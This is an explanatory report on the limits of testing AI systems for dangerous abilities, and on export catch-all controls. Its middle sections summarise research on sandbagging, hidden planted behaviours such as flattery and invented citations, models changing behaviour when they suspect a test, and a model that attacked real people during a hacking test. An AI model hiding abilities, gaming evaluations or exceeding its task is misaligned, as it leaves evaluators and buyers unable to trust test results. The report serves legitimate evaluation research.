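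Three other language models did the scoring, with moderate agreement and no human judges, and each average is based on about 20 audits, so the exact figures could change. They also measure tendencies, which may depend more on the scenario than abilities do. Still, the auditors in this experiment seem to have found more when someone had described what to look for, and no one can provide that description for an ability no one has anticipated. A buyer who reads that an automated audit "found little" should therefore ask what the auditor knew beforehand.

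Testers do better with automated help than alone, though perhaps not by enough. Park and colleagues had 71 people look for failures in AI shopping assistants. When a model suggested lines of attack, the average share of successful attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. But participants also tended to accept the model's assessments and draft reports with little change, which removed some of the intended human check on the model.

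### The arithmetic of finding nothing

Suppose a tester has named a task, and the system succeeds on each attempt with probability *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *n* fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the tester sees at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a system succeeds at a task in 0.1% of attempts, a tester who makes 300 attempts has about a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of missing the ability. A million attempts in use would produce about 1,000 successes. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies the number of attempts by the probability per attempt to estimate failures after release, as a first approximation. One city's assistant may never receive a million attempts at the same task, but the model behind it serves many other customers, and an attacker can automate the attempts.

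The tester does not know *p* and has to infer from 300 failures how high it could be. The usual method is to find the success rate at which that many failures in a row would have only a 5% chance of happening. Solving (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 1%, which is the 95% upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately the same bound. A system that fails 300 straight attempts could therefore still succeed almost 10,000 times in a million. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures in a row, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million.

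This calculation assumes that the tester recognises a success, that the system under test is the one people will use, that later users will try no harder than the tester did, and that the model is not underperforming because it has detected the test. The weakest assumption is usually that the attempts are independent. An average success rate of 0.1% could mean that every wording of a request works once in a thousand tries, or that one wording in a thousand works every time. A tester who picks one wording at random and repeats it 300 times will miss the ability about 74% of the time in the first case and 99.9% of the time in the second. A tester who tries 300 different wordings, drawn at random, will miss it about 74% of the time in both cases.

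Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this variation between requests in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimated how likely each request was to produce a given harmful output, even if it had not yet done so, and studied how the highest of these probabilities grew as they added requests. From 900 requests they could forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten. This improves on counting failures. However, the version of the method that takes less computation needs the probabilities the model assigns to its words, which Charnock and colleagues class as grey-box access. The forecast also holds only for further requests of the same kind.

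Better elicitation can provide more evidence than extra attempts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) illustrates this with invented rates. Suppose a skilled campaign would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If the campaign fails once, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were. Now suppose stock prompts succeed once in a thousand tries against the dangerous model and half as often against the acceptable one. About 4,400 of them would all have to fail to provide the same evidence. But a tester can learn how often a campaign would succeed only by trying it on models whose abilities are already known.

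These calculations don't apply across tasks, so they give no information about a task the tester never tried. For such a task *n* is zero, so the chance of having seen the ability is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁰ = 0, whatever *p* is, and the upper bound on the success rate is 100%. Three hundred failures at listing empty houses don't lower that bound for forging an inspector's letter. A tester may have good reasons to think that two tasks call for the same skill, but those reasons come from knowledge of the tasks and the model, not from the arithmetic.

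If the tests are a random sample of use, statisticians can estimate the chance of meeting a new kind of failure without knowing what it will be. Biologists do something similar when they estimate how likely the next animal they catch is to belong to a species they have not seen. I. J. Good and Alan Turing's classic estimate is the share of the catch made up of species caught exactly once. If 1,000 trial conversations with the permit assistant turned up eight kinds of failure that each occurred once, the estimated chance that the next conversation would bring a new kind would be about 0.8%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that gives an upper bound on this chance. The bound stays valid even when a developer checks it after every test and stops as soon as it is low enough.

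The guarantee covers the mix of tasks the tester sampled from, or a mix that differs from it in a known way. Realistic samples are becoming easier to get. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found that outsiders could use public chat collections to make informative estimates of how often a model would misbehave in use. But a sample of questions from the city's residents would mostly concern fences and forms. Testing on it could show that ordinary residents will rarely encounter anything new, but not what the assistant might do for a burglar, whose questions are not in the sample.

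### What a negative result entitles a buyer to believe

One repeatable success proves that a system can do a task, but a series of failures supports only a much narrower claim about similar attempts. Suppose the integrator's bid reports 300 varied attempts to get a list of empty houses from the assistant, all unsuccessful, and names the version, tools, token budget and safeguards in force. The city can then conclude that people who try about as hard, with the same set-up, will succeed less than about 1% of the time. It has no grounds to believe that the model is unable to compile the list, or that someone with more money or skill would fail too.

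If the safeguards were on during the test, the result applies only to the product with those safeguards on. That may be all the city wants to know, as long as the safeguards stay in place and nobody finds a way around them.

Published results often omit details needed to support even the narrow statement. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published accounts of how testers had run their seven tests or closely related ones. Of these, 69% omitted the token budget, 56% the number of runs per task, and 46% the number of answers the model could submit. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) finds that developers' reports of zero or near-zero results are based on different kinds of counts. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of one task, Anthropic's from a number of tasks with 30 attempts at each, and Google's from challenges with between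 5 and 30 attempts. A buyer who sees "0%" in a bid should ask what it is a percentage of.

A negative result can also become outdated quickly. In AISI's first trials of Claude Mythos Preview, the model could not finish the simulated attack on an industrial site. AISI later tested a newer version under the same name, and McFadyen and colleagues report that it was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulations. Anyone relying on the earlier result would have needed to know which version it applied to.

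If an ability would do serious harm by working even once, the city will rarely be able to run enough tests to feel safe, even if none of them draws the ability out. It would do better to limit what the assistant can access. For example, the integrator could restrict the permit tool to the logged-in resident's files. The model might still be able to work out which houses are empty, but it would not have the records it would need.

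## Experiments with abilities hidden on purpose

If a city tries 300 times to get a list of empty houses from its permit assistant and fails, it cannot tell whether the assistant lacks the ability or the testers lack the skill to elicit it. An ordinary evaluation cannot settle the question because nobody knows the right answer. Researchers can instead build a model with a hidden ability they know about and give it to testers who haven't been told about it. If the testers miss the ability, their methods are at fault. The researchers can also include models with no hidden ability and count how often the testers wrongly report one.

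Most of these experiments concern sandbagging, which means performing below true ability on a test, whether by the model's own doing or its developer's.

### Password-locked models

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, 2024) introduced a design that later experiments adopted. Researchers hide an ability the model has and keep a password that restores it. They can then compare the performance testers elicit without the password to the performance the model shows with it.

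Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations of a task was often enough to recover the whole locked ability. Training on one locked ability could also bring back others, even some locked with different passwords. When testers had no demonstrations and could only score the model's answers, they could still often recover the ability with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

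Greenblatt warned that fine-tuning may not reliably reveal a hidden ability that exceeds what people can demonstrate. Such abilities have become more common since 2024. For example, few people could have written a demonstration of how to find the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Claude Mythos Preview discovered.

Felix Hofstätter and colleagues also used password-locked models in *The Elicitation Game* (2025) and likewise found that fine-tuning on a few examples worked. Both experiments measured whether testers could recover a hidden ability. A buyer would also like to know whether testers can detect that a model is hiding something, which turned out to be harder.

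### The auditing game on sandbagging

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), most of them from AISI, set two small teams against each other. One team built five models, and the other had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests.

Two of the five models hid abilities. Cedar did so on a broad range of tests, while Oak hid only its skill at solving hacking puzzles. Baobab, Maple and Yew hid no abilities, but the builders had given Baobab and Maple harmless quirks to make them look suspicious, such as switching languages in the middle of an explanation. Yew was a small public model padded to look like a larger one. The testers also had a weaker model that wasn't hiding anything, for comparison.

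In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internals, but could not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. They identified Oak as hiding abilities, but wrongly flagged all three honest models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was also hiding abilities. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could fine-tune the models. They correctly flagged Cedar and cleared Maple, but missed Oak and still flagged Baobab and Yew. That made two correct classifications out of five, one fewer than they would have scored by calling every model honest.

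| Method | Access it needs | What it found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Ordinary use | Nothing on Cedar, some odd behaviour in Oak | Frequent, on honest models with and without quirks |
| Varying the prompt | Ordinary use | An 8-point gain for Oak on hacking puzzles, little for Cedar | Some honest models gained more than Cedar |
| Probes for deception | The model's internals | Strong signs on Cedar across many tests, nothing usable on Oak | Harmless quirks set them off |
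| Fine-tuning on one correct answer to the test in question | Fine-tuning | Both, though Oak only after the game | Honest models gained 10 points on some tests |
| Fine-tuning on a different test | Fine-tuning | Cedar only | The honest comparison model also gained 10 points |
| Training the model not to refuse | Fine-tuning | Neither | No model improved, and most scores fell |

In the first phase, the testers relied mostly on prompting, which misled them. They tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, including Bible verses, which should not help an honest model. But honest models often improved as much as sandbagging ones, and different models responded to different prompts, so the testers could not use the comparison model to judge how much improvement was normal.

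The testers misread transcripts partly because they expected to find something suspicious. Yew failed at tasks because it was a small model, but it looked like a big one, so its failures seemed deliberate. An automated reader flagged Baobab's failures as deliberate, partly because it rated a score of 49.9% as suspiciously close to half.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The testers trained theirs to distinguish honest from dishonest statements, and Cedar's scores were clearly elevated. This was the best evidence in the first phase, but the testers did not use it because they could not be sure what the probes had learned to detect.

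Fine-tuning was the strongest method. Training on a single correct answer, written by a more capable model, restored everything that Cedar and Oak had hidden on the test the answer came from. The testers ran out of time before trying this on the hacking puzzles, where it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. The password raised that score by only 13 points. Some of the gain from fine-tuning is ordinary improvement, so it does not measure how much a model was hiding. This improvement is also why honest models set off false alarms.

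The experiment with Oak also shows a limit to the encouraging result from 2024. Training Cedar on science questions raised its score on the hacking puzzles by 17 points, much as Greenblatt would have predicted, but training Oak on other tasks did not improve its hacking. To recover an ability hidden that narrowly, a tester has to think of the task first, which is the same obstacle as in ordinary elicitation.

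Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and they recommend that developers fine-tune on the kind of task in the test. This suits a buyer. The city mainly needs someone to find out whether its assistant can list empty houses, and it matters less whether the assistant was hiding that ability or had never shown it.

The sample was small, with one team of testers and two sandbaggers that both came from the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B. To win, the testers had to be nearly certain, which probably led them to exaggerate their confidence. In an easier practice round with five simpler models, they caught one of two sandbaggers, were moderately suspicious of the other and accused no honest model. Crude concealment is therefore much easier to spot.

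### AuditBench and the value of each tool

A contest between human teams is expensive, and nobody can rerun it once the testers know the answers. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the testers with an AI agent so they could repeat the same search with different tools. They planted each of 14 behaviours in four models, each trained differently, for a total of 56 models. The behaviours, which the models rarely admit to when asked, include flattering the user, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

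The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. Using only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Sheshadri and colleagues then gave it one extra tool at a time, with 16 runs for each model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate | Change in points |
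|---|---|---|
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing many varied inputs | 58.0% | +22.5 |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% | +17.7 |
| Writing the opening words of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% | +16.1 |
| Any of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% | −1.0 to −0.5 |
| Transcripts from the automated auditor Petri | 30.9% | −4.6 |
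| Adjusting the model's internals towards honesty | 22.3% | −13.2 |

Four more tools need access to the model's internals. Activation oracles, models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words, did better than ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours, as did a second kind of adjustment, derived from prompts that draw out confessions. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which translate internal activity into readable concepts or words, gave little benefit overall but could help in individual cases. For one version of a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 8 of 16 runs with a sparse autoencoder, compared with 1 of 16 by chatting.

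Several tools made the agent worse because they distracted it. Models adjusted towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent investigated these. When it had Petri's transcripts, it asked the model about a third as many questions of its own as it did without them. The agent also neglected useful tools. It never used raw text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper.

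AuditBench plants behaviours rather than abilities, so its success rates do not apply to a search for hidden abilities. A tester can notice flattery in nearly any conversation, but will see that a model can forge an inspector's letter only if someone asks it for one. AuditBench's lessons about tools apply better. Evidence does not help a tester who fails to think of the right explanation for it, and how well a tool works depends heavily on how the developer trained the model. Average success across the tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A buyer seldom knows which group a commercial model resembles.

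### Questioning a copy

In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (October 2026) tried an indirect approach using distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. They thought the student might learn the teacher's hidden behaviour sooner than its habit of concealing it, and so be easier to question.

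Researchers had 14 of the AuditBench models, the teachers, answer everyday chat requests, and trained student models on the answers. They then put the same questions to teachers and students. Under the most direct questioning, the teachers confessed in about 22% of answers and the students in 65%. With a milder appeal to honesty, the rates were 7% and 40%. The students' figures are their peak rates over the course of training, since some students confessed less as training went on. Students of a teacher with no hidden behaviour almost never confessed to 12 of the 14 behaviours, but they falsely confessed to each of the other two in up to 16.5% of answers.

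The approach works much less well under two conditions that are likely in practice. When the student was a smaller model with a different base, the confession rate fell to 18%, below the teachers' own rate. When the teachers had been trained more thoroughly not to confess, the students' rate was only 7%. Prasanna and colleagues therefore suggest using an earlier version of the suspect model as the student, but for most commercial models, only the developer has one.

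In the other half of the paper, the researchers tried to pass on an ability without an unwanted trait. Their teacher model was good at mathematics and had instructions to love a certain animal, which stood in for a harmful tendency. They removed every answer that mentioned the animal, but the students still named it as their favourite 34% of the time. Training on 1,000 examples sixteen times, instead of 16,000 examples once, cut this to 2% and kept the gain in mathematics. An integrator that trains a small, cheap model on a larger one's answers could pass on traits that nobody would notice by reading the training data.

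### When the model suspects a test

In all these experiments, researchers decide in advance what the model hides and when. A commercial model might instead notice that it is being tested and change its behaviour, which researchers call evaluation awareness. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs of one AISI pre-release test.

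A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) recounts how Anthropic looked inside the model for signs that such awareness affected its choices. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal evidence linking the model's awareness of a test to some choice it made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic said almost nothing about how the awareness changed those choices, or by how much.

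In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of a task designed to tempt it. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it shows that the model behaved better when told it was being tested, not that it withheld an ability.

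An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters for a test of ability. Suppose a buyer thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability, and the test normally brings out the ability 90% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops from 50% to about 9%. Now suppose the model notices the test 96% of the time and, when it does, deliberately fails with probability *h*. A model with the ability then fails with probability 0.96*h* + 0.1(1 − 0.96*h*). If *h* is 0, the chance that a model which failed has the ability is still about 9%, however often it notices the test. That chance rises to about 24% if *h* is 0.25 and to 49% if *h* is 1, in which case the buyer learns almost nothing from the failure.

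The 96% figure therefore makes a failed test weaker evidence that Mythos 5.2 lacks an ability, but it doesn't prove that the model held anything back. The figure also comes from a single test, and the model may be more or less suspicious in others.

Testers can make their tests more realistic. UK AISI built a tool on top of Petri that simulates the settings in which people use a model. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, argues that outside testers also need access to the model's internals, because a model can recognise a test without writing this down. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators to count undesired behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation. They studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during a hacking test, tried to attack real people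 who had nothing to do with the test. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that such people were simulated.

### Whether planted concealment resembles the real thing

No commercial model is known to come with a password, so these results may not apply outside the laboratory, as the researchers largely acknowledge. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that began to sandbag on its own might have to reason about when to do so, and a monitor could catch that reasoning. Such a model might also resist fine-tuning in ways that a password-locked model does not. Sheshadri and colleagues add that their narrow training may leave traces that make their models easier to audit. Prasanna and colleagues write that no existing test model reliably evades audits by strategy. Nobody therefore knows whether real concealment would be easier or harder to find than the planted kind.

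Some concealment in real systems may resemble the concealment in these experiments. A developer that wanted to pass a safety test could train a model to underperform on it, much as the builders did in the auditing game. A careless developer could hide an ability by accident, for example by trying to remove dangerous knowledge but only suppressing it. Prasanna and colleagues also point to work by Casademunt and colleagues (2026) on censored open-weight models, whose concealment was not planted by researchers.

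The false alarms came from models that concealed nothing, so they do not depend on how realistic the planted concealment was. Yew had no planted quirk, yet testers with hundreds of hours of experience wrongly flagged it twice. The planted experiments are a poor guide to how often commercial models hide abilities, but they give good reason to distrust anyone who claims to have detected sandbagging from transcripts alone.

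### What a buyer with ordinary access could have found

A buyer with only a chat window could have found the conspicuous behaviours in AuditBench. Through chat alone, the agent identified the model that shows strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. Over the whole set it succeeded about a third of the time. It had ten guesses per run, so even a success would leave a buyer with one correct suspicion and up to nine false ones. The agent could also write the model's standing instructions, which the integrator controls in a finished product such as the permit assistant.

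The same buyer would probably have done worse in the auditing game. Reading transcripts and varying prompts would have turned up some odd behaviour in Oak, nothing against Cedar, and plenty of reasons to reject three honest models, so the city might well have bought Cedar.

The method that worked best needs one correct answer and permission to fine-tune. The city could supply the answer by compiling a short list of empty houses from its own records, using invented permit files to protect residents. It could then ask the integrator to have the developer fine-tune a copy of the model on that example and report how well the copy does on a fresh set. If the integrator cannot arrange this, the city should treat a low score on the original test as evidence only about the prompts used.

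## Catch-all export controls

Even good testers miss some of what a system can do, but export law can control a product without the exporter knowing all its capabilities. A catch-all control requires a licence, based on the intended user or use, for an item that is on no control list. Someone still has to know, suspect or find out what the customer wants the item for.

### Why governments went beyond lists

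Export control normally begins with a list. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains the Commerce Control List, which sorts goods, software and technology into ten categories, such as computers and sensors. An exporter looks for an entry that matches its product, then checks whether the destination requires a licence. European exporters use a similar list, Annex I of the EU's dual-use regulation. Lists are fairly easy to follow because exporters can compare their products with the descriptions. But a list covers only dangers that its drafters foresaw, and weapons programmes also need pumps, motors and spare parts that ordinary factories buy every day.

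In the 1980s Iraq built up its weapons programmes partly by buying industrial goods and expertise from foreign companies. The Wisconsin Project, a US group that tracks the spread of weapons technology, reports in *Tug of war over high-tech exports* that the German defence firm MBB helped Iraq make missiles and gasoline bombs. On December 13, 1990, the White House (1990) announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which extended licensing to exports that might contribute to missiles or to chemical or biological weapons. Similar rules already existed for nuclear weapons.

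Bush (1991), in *Message to the Congress Reporting on the National Emergency*, described the first three regulations. Two extended the lists, one by raising the number of controlled chemical ingredients from 11 to 50 and the other by requiring licences to send certain equipment to 28 destinations. The third, then still a proposal, was the catch-all, which would require a licence for any export if the exporter "knows or is informed" that it is destined for such weapons.

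The European Community adopted a catch-all control in December 1994, in its first common rules on dual-use exports. The current version is in *Regulation (EU) 2021/821*.

Whether to sell can remain an open question even when the user is known. In its December 1990 announcement, the White House also approved several exports of powerful computers. The Wisconsin Project's *Sensitive U.S. Exports to WMD Procurement Agents in Iraq* objected that one was going to a Brazilian aircraft company with a history of helping Iraq develop long-range missiles. The White House had considered the risk and relied on safeguards to keep the computers in civilian use.

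### What the exporter knows

BIS's *§ 744.4 Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses*, an American catch-all control in the Export Administration Regulations, requires a licence for any item under BIS's jurisdiction, listed or not, if the exporter knows that someone will use it to develop, produce or stockpile chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world. None of the usual licence exceptions applies. BIS refuses the licence if the export would make a "material contribution" to the weapons.

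BIS's *Part 772* defines knowledge to include both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer this awareness if an exporter consciously disregarded facts it had or wilfully avoided learning the facts.

Under Article 4 of the European regulation, an exporter that is aware of a prohibited use must notify its national authority, which decides whether to require a licence. Prohibited uses are mainly weapons of mass destruction, missiles that can carry them, and military uses in countries under an arms embargo. Member states may also require a licence when the exporter only has grounds for suspecting such a use. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026) shows that 16 of the 27 have done so, but not Germany or France. The 16 include Belgium, where the rule covers only Flanders and Wallonia.

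| Situation | US rule on chemical and biological weapons | EU rule on weapons uses |
|---|---|---|
| The exporter knows of the use | It needs a licence | It must notify the authority, which decides |
| The exporter has grounds for suspicion | It should inquire, and may ship if the answers resolve the suspicion | It needs a licence in 16 member states |
| The government has told the exporter of the risk | It needs a licence | It needs a licence |
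| The exporter has no knowledge, suspicion or notice | It needs no licence under this rule | It needs no licence under this rule |

Other articles extend the European catch-all beyond weapons. Article 5 covers unlisted surveillance products that may serve internal repression or serious violations of human rights, but only if they were "specially designed" for covert surveillance, so it depends on the product's design as well as its use. Article 9 lets a member state ban, or require a licence to export, other unlisted dual-use items for reasons of public security or human rights, and it may draw up a national list for this purpose. Under Article 10, another member state's authority can require a licence for an item on that list by informing the exporter that the item may be put to a use of concern.

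### What the government tells the exporter

BIS can also impose a licence requirement by notifying a company that it needs a licence. Section 744.4 allows this for a particular export, or for specified items going to a particular user, if BIS sees an "unacceptable risk" that the items will end up in chemical or biological weapons. This provision and similar ones in part 744 are the legal basis for the is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June 2026.

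The Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at their direction, gives the notice. If the notice is oral, a signed letter must follow within two working days. In its introduction to part 744, BIS lists nine provisions that allow such notices, on matters from nuclear weapons to military intelligence. A company that receives a notice while its goods are in transit must stop until it has a licence.

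BIS can act on a risk that a weapons programme will use an item, whereas the exporter's own duty begins when it knows that this will happen. BIS may also have intelligence that the exporter lacks, so it can stop a sale that looks normal to the seller. But an individual notice binds only the company that receives it, so the customer can try another supplier unless BIS notifies the other suppliers too or changes the regulations. Companies also cannot treat the absence of a notice as permission, because they must still act on their own knowledge.

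### An order for twelve drive shafts

Suppose a US manufacturer makes steel drive shafts for industrial mixers. The shafts are not on any export control list. An overseas company that sells office furniture orders twelve and declines the installation included in the price.

The manufacturer checks the control list and finds no matching entry. It then checks the buyer's name. BIS's *Guidance on end-user and end-use controls and U.S. person controls* describes several lists of restricted people and organisations, such as the Entity List, which names parties that threaten US security or foreign policy interests. The furniture company is on none of them. If lists were the only control, the manufacturer could now ship.

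In *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, BIS tells exporters to look for red flags, meaning circumstances that suggest an improper use, user or destination. Examples include a product that does not fit the buyer's business, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers, and a buyer that declines routine installation. The manufacturer could have relied on what the buyer told it if there were no red flags, but this order has both of these, so the manufacturer has a duty to ask who will use the shafts, where and for what.

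The buyer replies that the shafts are for a client's food factory. When the manufacturer asks for the client's name, the buyer refuses, and in its next e-mail it calls the factory a shampoo plant. The buyer might have explained both flags by providing the client's name and address and a letter from the client's engineers saying they install their own parts. The manufacturer could then have kept the correspondence and shipped the order.

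Under the guidance, the manufacturer can now either refrain from the sale or send BIS the relevant information, usually in a licence application. If it ships anyway and the shafts go to a chemical weapons plant, BIS could use the unexplained flags as evidence that the manufacturer knew. The flags prove nothing by themselves, since a trader may hide a client's name just to stop the manufacturer from selling to the client directly. But the order is small and a licence application takes work, so the manufacturer turns down the order.

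This decision protects the manufacturer but does little to stop the buyer, because BIS has not been told and the furniture company can go to another supplier with a better story. In Austria, the exporter would have needed a licence if it had grounds for suspecting a weapons use. Germany has not adopted this suspicion rule, so the exporter would have had to notify the authority only if it was aware of the use.

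### Whether a seller who never looks is safe

Under the US rules, an exporter that sees no red flags generally has no duty to investigate its customers, but it cannot avoid these duties by deliberately keeping itself ignorant. The guidance forbids such "self-blinding", for example by instructing sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what they will do with a product. Such a policy would not protect the company from liability, and BIS would usually treat it as an aggravating factor. The company also needs a way for staff to report suspicions to someone senior, since BIS may regard the lack of one as self-blinding too.

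Enforcement cases show how uncertain it is when a company counts as having knowledge. GW Thompson Law, a law firm's blog, describes a case against Unisol over a sale of cameras. Another company had warned Unisol, and BIS treated the warning as giving Unisol knowledge that the sale was illegal. According to the blog, the charges did not address whether anyone at Unisol had read the warning. Export Law Blog, discussing a case against Amplifier Research, raises the related question of when an employee's knowledge becomes the company's. The definition of knowledge does not specify this. BIS warns in its guidance that a company can be liable for what an employee knows, but also notes that the guidance does not change or interpret the regulations.

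All of this concerns what the seller knows about the customer. The guidance does not tell sellers to test their own products for dangerous abilities. The ban on self-blinding covers information that reaches a firm in the normal course of business, and an ability the firm has never tested for has not produced any such information. A developer that never checked whether its model could write exploits would therefore probably be safe, while one that had found the ability would have to take it into account when a suspicious customer appeared. This gives developers a small reason not to test, much like the one Polinsky and Shavell found in their model of product disclosure.

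A seller that does not know what its product can do will also miss some of the red flags about a customer. The manufacturer could see that drive shafts did not suit a furniture company because it knew what they were for. This knowledge matters even though the catch-all does not require an official list of what an item can do.

In its *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004), BIS proposed a stricter standard that would have judged exporters by what a reasonable person would have recognised and replaced "high probability" with "more likely than not". The reasonable-person test might have made it riskier for exporters to avoid looking. BIS also proposed a safe harbour, a set of steps that would protect an exporter who followed them. But the definition in force in August 2026 still used "high probability".

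In September 2025, BIS also added a rule for exporters that know a foreign party to a sale has an owner on certain restricted lists. They had to determine how much of the company that owner held or, if they could not, obtain any licence the owner's status would require. The exporter, rather than the public, therefore bore the consequences of not knowing. BIS suspended the rule for a year in November 2025. A similar rule for AI could require a seller either to test a model for a named ability or to proceed as though the model had it.

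### How well the controls have worked

The benefits of a catch-all are hard to measure because nobody can count the sales that exporters quietly abandon. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), written for the US Congress, concluded that export controls in general could delay weapons programmes and make them costlier, but could not completely block them. Their effectiveness depended heavily on cooperation between countries, because few of the technologies such programmes needed were available only from the United States. In a 1991 statement, the White House drew the same lesson from the Gulf War.

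The report also found that exporters needed more help from the government to recognise suspicious buyers. It discussed a regular public bulletin on the risks, but warned that publishing suspicions could expose intelligence sources or harm innocent companies. One of its options for relieving industry was to abolish the tests of what an exporter knows or has reason to know. The office therefore knew that a rule without a list shifts work and uncertainty onto the seller.

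During Russia's war against Ukraine, Western components kept turning up in Russian weapons, even though Part 744 requires a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, that is going to a Russian military user. Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University law blog, advised manufacturers to expect regulators to use the "high probability" definition against them. But a manufacturer will struggle to recognise that its goods are going to a Russian military user when its customer is a distributor in a third country and the goods change hands several times.

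The United States, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom responded with the Common High Priority List, which gives the customs codes of 50 types of goods that Russia seeks for its weapons. BIS advises banks to check their customers, and where appropriate those customers' own customers, against lists of entities that have shipped these goods to Russia since 2023. Companies and a free project compile those lists from public trade data. A match is a reason to look for red flags rather than proof of wrongdoing.

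The governments had returned to a list because a general duty to be careful was not enough. A seller of thousands of components needs to know which ones deserve attention, and a bank that finances the sale may know almost nothing about electronics. This list was easier to write than one in 1990 would have been, because investigators could examine the weapons. Article 5 of the European regulation provides for a similar step. If all member states agree that certain surveillance products need a licence, the European Commission publishes the details, so that exporters throughout the Union are warned about what one country discovered.

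### Selling a model instead of a drive shaft

For AI, the most useful feature of catch-all controls is that a government can restrict a sale without first listing everything the product can do. An is-informed letter can also take effect within days, whereas a new list entry takes much longer to write and may be outdated when the next model appears. But a catch-all still needs a list of forbidden uses. Article 4 covers weapons and certain military uses, so it would not apply to a criminal's use of a model to break into a bank. Article 5 would cover a general-purpose model only if someone had specially designed it for covert surveillance.

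Red flags work less well for language models because ordinary businesses buy them. A seller would find it odd if a bakery ordered several lasers, but not if it subscribed to a language model, even one that is very good at hacking. The seller would have to look for more unusual signs, such as the bakery asking for a version without safeguards.

One customer can also use a model for thousands of purposes. A drive shaft goes into one machine, so it makes sense to ask what the machine is for. But a buyer of a coding assistant, when asked the same question, can truthfully answer "writing software" and then use it to attack a hospital the following month. *Double-edged tech*, a think-tank brief from the Centre for Future Generations, argues that dual-use rules fit general-purpose AI poorly because the rules focus on specific uses.

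Unlike a maker of drive shafts, a developer that hosts its own model can see what customers do after the sale. Its usage records may contain better evidence than any answer on an order form. If it stopped keeping those records to avoid bad news, BIS might well call that self-blinding. A developer that, for privacy reasons, had never kept them would have a stronger defence.

Many AI sales also involve no shipment. The European definition of export includes making software available electronically to people outside the Union, which clearly covers a model that a foreign customer downloads. It is less clear whether the definition covers a customer who sends questions to a model on a European server and receives only the answers. Under BIS's red-flag guidance on a related case, a company that rents out computing power to train certain controlled models for a foreign customer should ask whether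 the customer intends to export the finished model. A January 2025 rule added this red flag, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

Catch-all controls are even harder to apply to open-weight models. The Centre for Future Generations notes that the European regulation exempts software generally available to the public. Even without that exemption, the developer of an open-weight model has no order to examine and often does not know who uses it.

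Catch-all controls don't help a city that buys a permit assistant from a firm in its own country, because the sale is not an export. Even in an export sale, the seller gives the information to the government, and most of it is about the buyer. The buyer learns nothing about what else the product can do, though it may be able to infer from the delay that someone has concerns.

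## The June 2026 export order on two Anthropic models

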